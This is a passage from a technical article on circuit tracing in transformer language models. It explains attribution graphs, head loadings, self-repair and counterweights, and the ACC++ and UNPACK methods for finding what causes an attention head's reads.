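*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's earlier tracing method, which is based on this. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a small number of active features, and freezes the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The total input to each feature is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm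 prunes the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent.

Other researchers have applied the approach to a Gemma model that processes images as well as text (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) and to an image generator (*DifFRACT*, 2026). *DifFRACT* leaves the reasons for each read to future work, as "a separate, harder problem".

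Freezing the attention weights removes the effect of queries and keys. Suppose a head can read from two positions, which hold the values 10 and 20 and have scores of 2 and 0. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the head returns 11.2. A change in an earlier layer then raises the second score to 4 without altering either value. The real head now returns 18.8, but with frozen weights it still returns 11.2, so the attribution graph has no edge for the change.

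An attribution graph therefore shows what the heads copied between positions but not why they read from those positions, as with the Aunt Sally prompt. In another example, a model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but gives "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the heads read, in which case the graph understates the word's influence.

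The graph is also accurate only near the recorded run. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the real model and in its frozen replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the two models diverged further in later layers. The researchers suspect that the frozen rescaling explains much of the error in the size of the effects, so frozen attention may not be the main cause of the mismatch.

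### Which heads carried the information

An edge in such a graph can also combine the effects of many heads. Suppose two features are five layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer. At each layer, information can pass through any of the 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives 13 choices. Over five layers there are 13⁵ = 371,293 paths. One of them uses no heads, so it can only connect features at the same position. The count leaves out intermediate positions. A path from position 3 to position 12 could stop at any position in between, and each choice of stops is a separate path.

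Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighboring layers. Information can pass through at most one head on such an edge. The edge has three parts, one for attention, one for the MLP and one for what simply remains in the residual stream. The attention part is a sum with one term for each head, called the head loading:

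`loading of head h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × (weight that h puts on p_s at p_t)`

Here the source feature, at position p_s, has strength a_s and direction v_s, and the target feature, at the reading position p_t, has strength a_t and direction v_t. The term in the first brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Each edge now needs 12 loadings instead of 371,293 paths, although several heads can still share an edge.

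The drawback is that edges now have to pass through the MLPs themselves, which transcoders had replaced. MLPs are nonlinear, so the contributions are only local approximations and may not hold for a slightly different prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried training features on the outputs of the attention layers, and training replacements for those layers. In both cases, errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

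The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University nevertheless replaced the attention layers. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the feature-browsing website Neuronpedia, presents the team's graphs for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each attention feature has its own node, which lists the query and key features that contributed most to its reads. A graph can therefore show both what a head copied and why it read from that position, at least for the replacement model.

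Training a model to use sparser attention also reduces the number of heads to examine. In the sparse version of GPT-2 that Draye and colleagues trained, 3.4 times fewer heads on average accounted for 90 percent of the influence between two features.

### Attention weight is a poor measure of information

A head loading is the attention weight multiplied by the effect of the OV circuit, so calculating it requires both. In this invented example, the source feature has a strength of 2 and the target feature has a strength of 1.

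| Head | Attention weight on the source | OV term | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.60 |

Head A attends almost entirely to the source position, but its OV circuit discards most of the feature. Head B puts only a fifth of its attention on that position but carries far more of the feature. Head C weakens the target feature, so removing that head would strengthen the connection.

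Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, measured this difference in GPT-2 small. They used a standard test called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". For three heads that copy the right name to the end of the prompt, they compared the direction of each position's contribution with that of the head's total output. The average cosine similarity over ten prompts was 0.93 for the right name and 0.08 for the marker at the start of the text. These heads can therefore put weight on the marker with little effect on their output.

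Two 2026 posts on a personal website describe a small experiment in which attention weights stopped showing the source at all. In *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference*, a transformer receives a string of memory bits followed by an address, and must output the bit at that address. As with induction, one layer is not enough, because the address takes up several tokens. In a two-layer model with a small memory, the first layer gathers the address and the second puts almost all its attention on the right memory cell. With a larger memory, two layers failed even when the model was wider or trained for longer, but adding a third layer solved the task.

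*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* reports that in the deeper model, flipping the bit at the given address changed the output to match about 99.5 percent of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it only about 0.5 percent of the time. The model was clearly using the right cell, but for most addresses the final position barely concentrated its attention there, so a read set defined by a high attention threshold would have missed it.

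Interchange interventions recovered the route. The experiment compared a run on the original memory with one in which the addressed bit was flipped, and copied the original run's residual stream into the flipped run at one layer and position at a time. The places where this restored the original answer traced the bit from its cell toward the final position, layer by layer. The data refuted two simpler explanations, that one particular layer refines the lookup and that the heads divide the addresses among themselves.

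This is one toy model, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the mismatch came from values and how much from the lookup being spread over several heads and layers. Part of the mismatch may also have arisen because an earlier head had already moved the bit to an intermediate position, so the final position could get it from there without attending to the original cell.

### When a change alters the route

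Flipping a memory bit changes what a cell holds but not the address, so the model should look up the same cell in both runs. In ordinary text, one word often affects both what a head reads and where it reads. Replacing "Sally" with "table" changes what a head would copy from that position, but it also changes the key that led the head to read there. The head may attend to another name instead, and its new output can then change the queries and keys of later heads. The difference between the two answers combines all these effects.

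Other parts of the model can also compensate for a lost read, which researchers call self-repair. In the Aunt Sally experiment, much of the self-repair seems to have come from other heads changing where they read, since freezing their attention weights more than halved the number of heads Kamath and colleagues had to alter.

Self-repair can make an important read look unimportant. A C program can behave similarly if it follows a second pointer only when the first is null. Setting the first pointer to null makes the program follow the second, which may leave the result unchanged. A trace of the original run should still include the first pointer and omit the second, which that run never used.

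However, some apparent self-repair happens without a backup switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many components, which they call counterweights, constantly oppose another component, and that removing the other component only ends this opposition. They tested this by asking four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer.

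Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal in those neurons. At a strength λ of 1, the neurons had their original values, and at −1 they had the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer. At 0 they carried no information about which statement was true. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component to the correct answer nearly followed a straight line:

`contribution = own + γ × λ`

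Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the original run and 1 when λ is 0. It responds to the signal in the same way throughout, although a researcher who saw only those two results might think a backup had switched on.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9 percent of the component's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The proportion may differ elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 components for their effect on words related to truth and falsehood.

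*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights are only part of the explanation. It compares removing a set of retrieval heads completely with removing only what they pass directly to certain later heads. Heads that normally suppress copying contributed more to the answer when they lost this direct input, as expected of counterweights. Backup heads responded to the complete removal but hardly at all to the loss of direct input, so their response must depend on something else that the removal changes, perhaps a signal that reaches them through other components.

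### Finding what caused a read without changing the run

Analyzing a run without intervening in the model is one way to avoid self-repair. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split attention scores in GPT-2 small along the singular vectors of each head's QK matrix. They treated the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise. Often only two or three terms remained, which they could trace to earlier heads. They left out MLPs and reads from the first position, and they explained each score without accounting for competition from other positions.

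Franco and Crovella later developed this into a method called ACC++. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe how it finds what caused a read:

1. Choose a head, the position that reads and the position it reads from.
2. Split the residual stream at the reading position into the token's own vector and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs.
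3. Split each of these along the head's singular vectors. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then remove candidates, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The method does the same for the keys, but removes each candidate from all the visible positions at once because those positions compete for attention. The estimate in step 4 is based on what a candidate adds to the chosen position's score, minus the weighted average of what it adds to all the scores. A candidate that adds 3 to every score therefore gets an estimate of zero.

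The threshold depends on how many positions the head can read from. In the name task, it is 2.5 divided by that number, or 0.125 for 20 positions. Suppose the chosen position scores 4 and the other 19 score 0, so the chosen position's weight is 0.74. One candidate supplies 2.5 of the 4 points and another supplies the remaining 1.5. Removing the larger one lowers the weight to 0.19, which is still above the threshold. Removing both lowers it to 0.05, so ACC++ reports both as causes of the read.

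ACC++ then examines the heads that produced those signals and continues backward. The resulting graphs are much smaller than those of its immediate predecessor, ACC, as the averages for the name task show:

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller graphs matched previously known circuits about as well as the larger ones did. Removing the signals changed performance on the name task far more than removing random signals, so at least some of them affect the answer as well as the attention weights. Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal, then used a statistical test to check whether a judging model accepted the description more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of the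 descriptions passed, as did 50 percent in Pythia and 31 percent in Gemma, but a description could pass without being precise.

In GPT-2, the causes of a read changed with the prompt. The graphs formed two groups according to which name came first. The same head copied the correct name in both groups, but it received different signals. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head matched on that mark. When the correct name came first, the head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. A list of reads would not show this difference, because the same head found the right name both times.

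Pythia's graphs depended more on the wording of the prompt than on the order of the names. In a multilingual model, the graphs grouped first by name order and then by language, even though the languages shared many components. Franco and colleagues found that related languages had more similar graphs, but the evidence is weak because it covers only four languages.

ACC++ cannot trace a signal back through an MLP, so its explanation is incomplete whenever an MLP helped build a query or key. It also explains individual attention weights, so it can identify a signal that is essential to a read even when that read has little effect on the answer.

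### Following credit through queries, keys and values

Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, works backward from the predicted token. It first measures how much each component contributes to that token's score. It divides an attention head's credit among the positions the head read from, then among the earlier components that supplied the queries, keys and values. It treats MLPs similarly, because each neuron compares the residual stream with a fixed pattern and adds a fixed vector, scaled by how well the two match. UNPACK can therefore continue through MLPs, where ACC++ stops.

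Chen and colleagues tested six versions on 100 prompts of the name task with GPT-2 small. The three versions that traced credit only through keys ranked the correct name first in 1, 2 and 21 percent of prompts. The three that also used queries and values did so in 51, 64 and 97 percent. Much of the difference among these last three came from the marker at the start of the text. Excluding it raised them all to at least 98 percent, and the keys-only versions to between 38 and 58 percent. These results show that keys alone are not enough, but they don't separate the benefit of queries from that of values.

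Giving the correct name the most credit is a fairly easy test, since the model copies that name into its answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also traced the score of the wrong name, which appears twice in each prompt. With the best version of the trace, the first mention received 22.2 percent of the positive credit and the second only 7.3 percent. This reflects how the model uses the second mention, as a sign that the name is a repetition and should not be the answer. The first mention also received more credit than the second in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When a prompt contained three different names, the last one received 23.9 percent of the credit for its own score and 8.7 percent of the credit for an unrelated name's score.

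UNPACK depends on several choices about how to share credit, such as giving equal shares to queries, keys and values. It also has to discard small paths because the number of paths grows so quickly, and those small paths may matter in combination. Chen and colleagues warn that MLPs and early heads can collect a lot of credit simply because many paths pass through them. Like ACC++, UNPACK describes one run and cannot show what the model would have done after a change.

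### What to record, freeze and vary

Someone tracing why a model predicted "Sally" should record each head's attention scores and weights at every visible position, including positions that received little weight, because they competed with "Sally" for attention. The record should also include what each head's OV circuit passed on and the error terms left over from any features. Each entry should be labeled by layer, since a single position can hold a pointer at one layer and the information itself at another.

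Different interventions then test different parts of the explanation:

| Change | Hold fixed | What a different answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Values at "Sally" | All attention weights | The contents reached the answer by the recorded routes |
| Keys at "Sally" in selected heads | Values at "Sally" and the other heads' attention weights | The selected heads' choice of position mattered |
| Queries in selected heads | The other heads' attention weights | What those heads were looking for mattered |
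| Everything at "Sally" | Nothing | The word mattered, by any route |

Running an intervention with and without frozen attention weights gives an estimate of how much of its effect rerouting hides. Suppose that changing the keys in the selected heads lowers the model's preference for "Sally" by 6 points when the other heads' weights are frozen, but by only 2 when they are free. Changes in where the other heads read then offset 4 points of the effect. Freezing attention doesn't prevent all self-repair, because MLPs can still compensate for the change, and many of the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found were MLP neurons.

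Researchers should then repeat the trace on prompts that vary one thing at a time, such as the order of the names, the wording or the distance between mentions. GPT-2's name task shows why they need to recheck the causes of each read even if the same head gives the right answer. The combined traces list routes the model uses, but it may use other routes on untested prompts.
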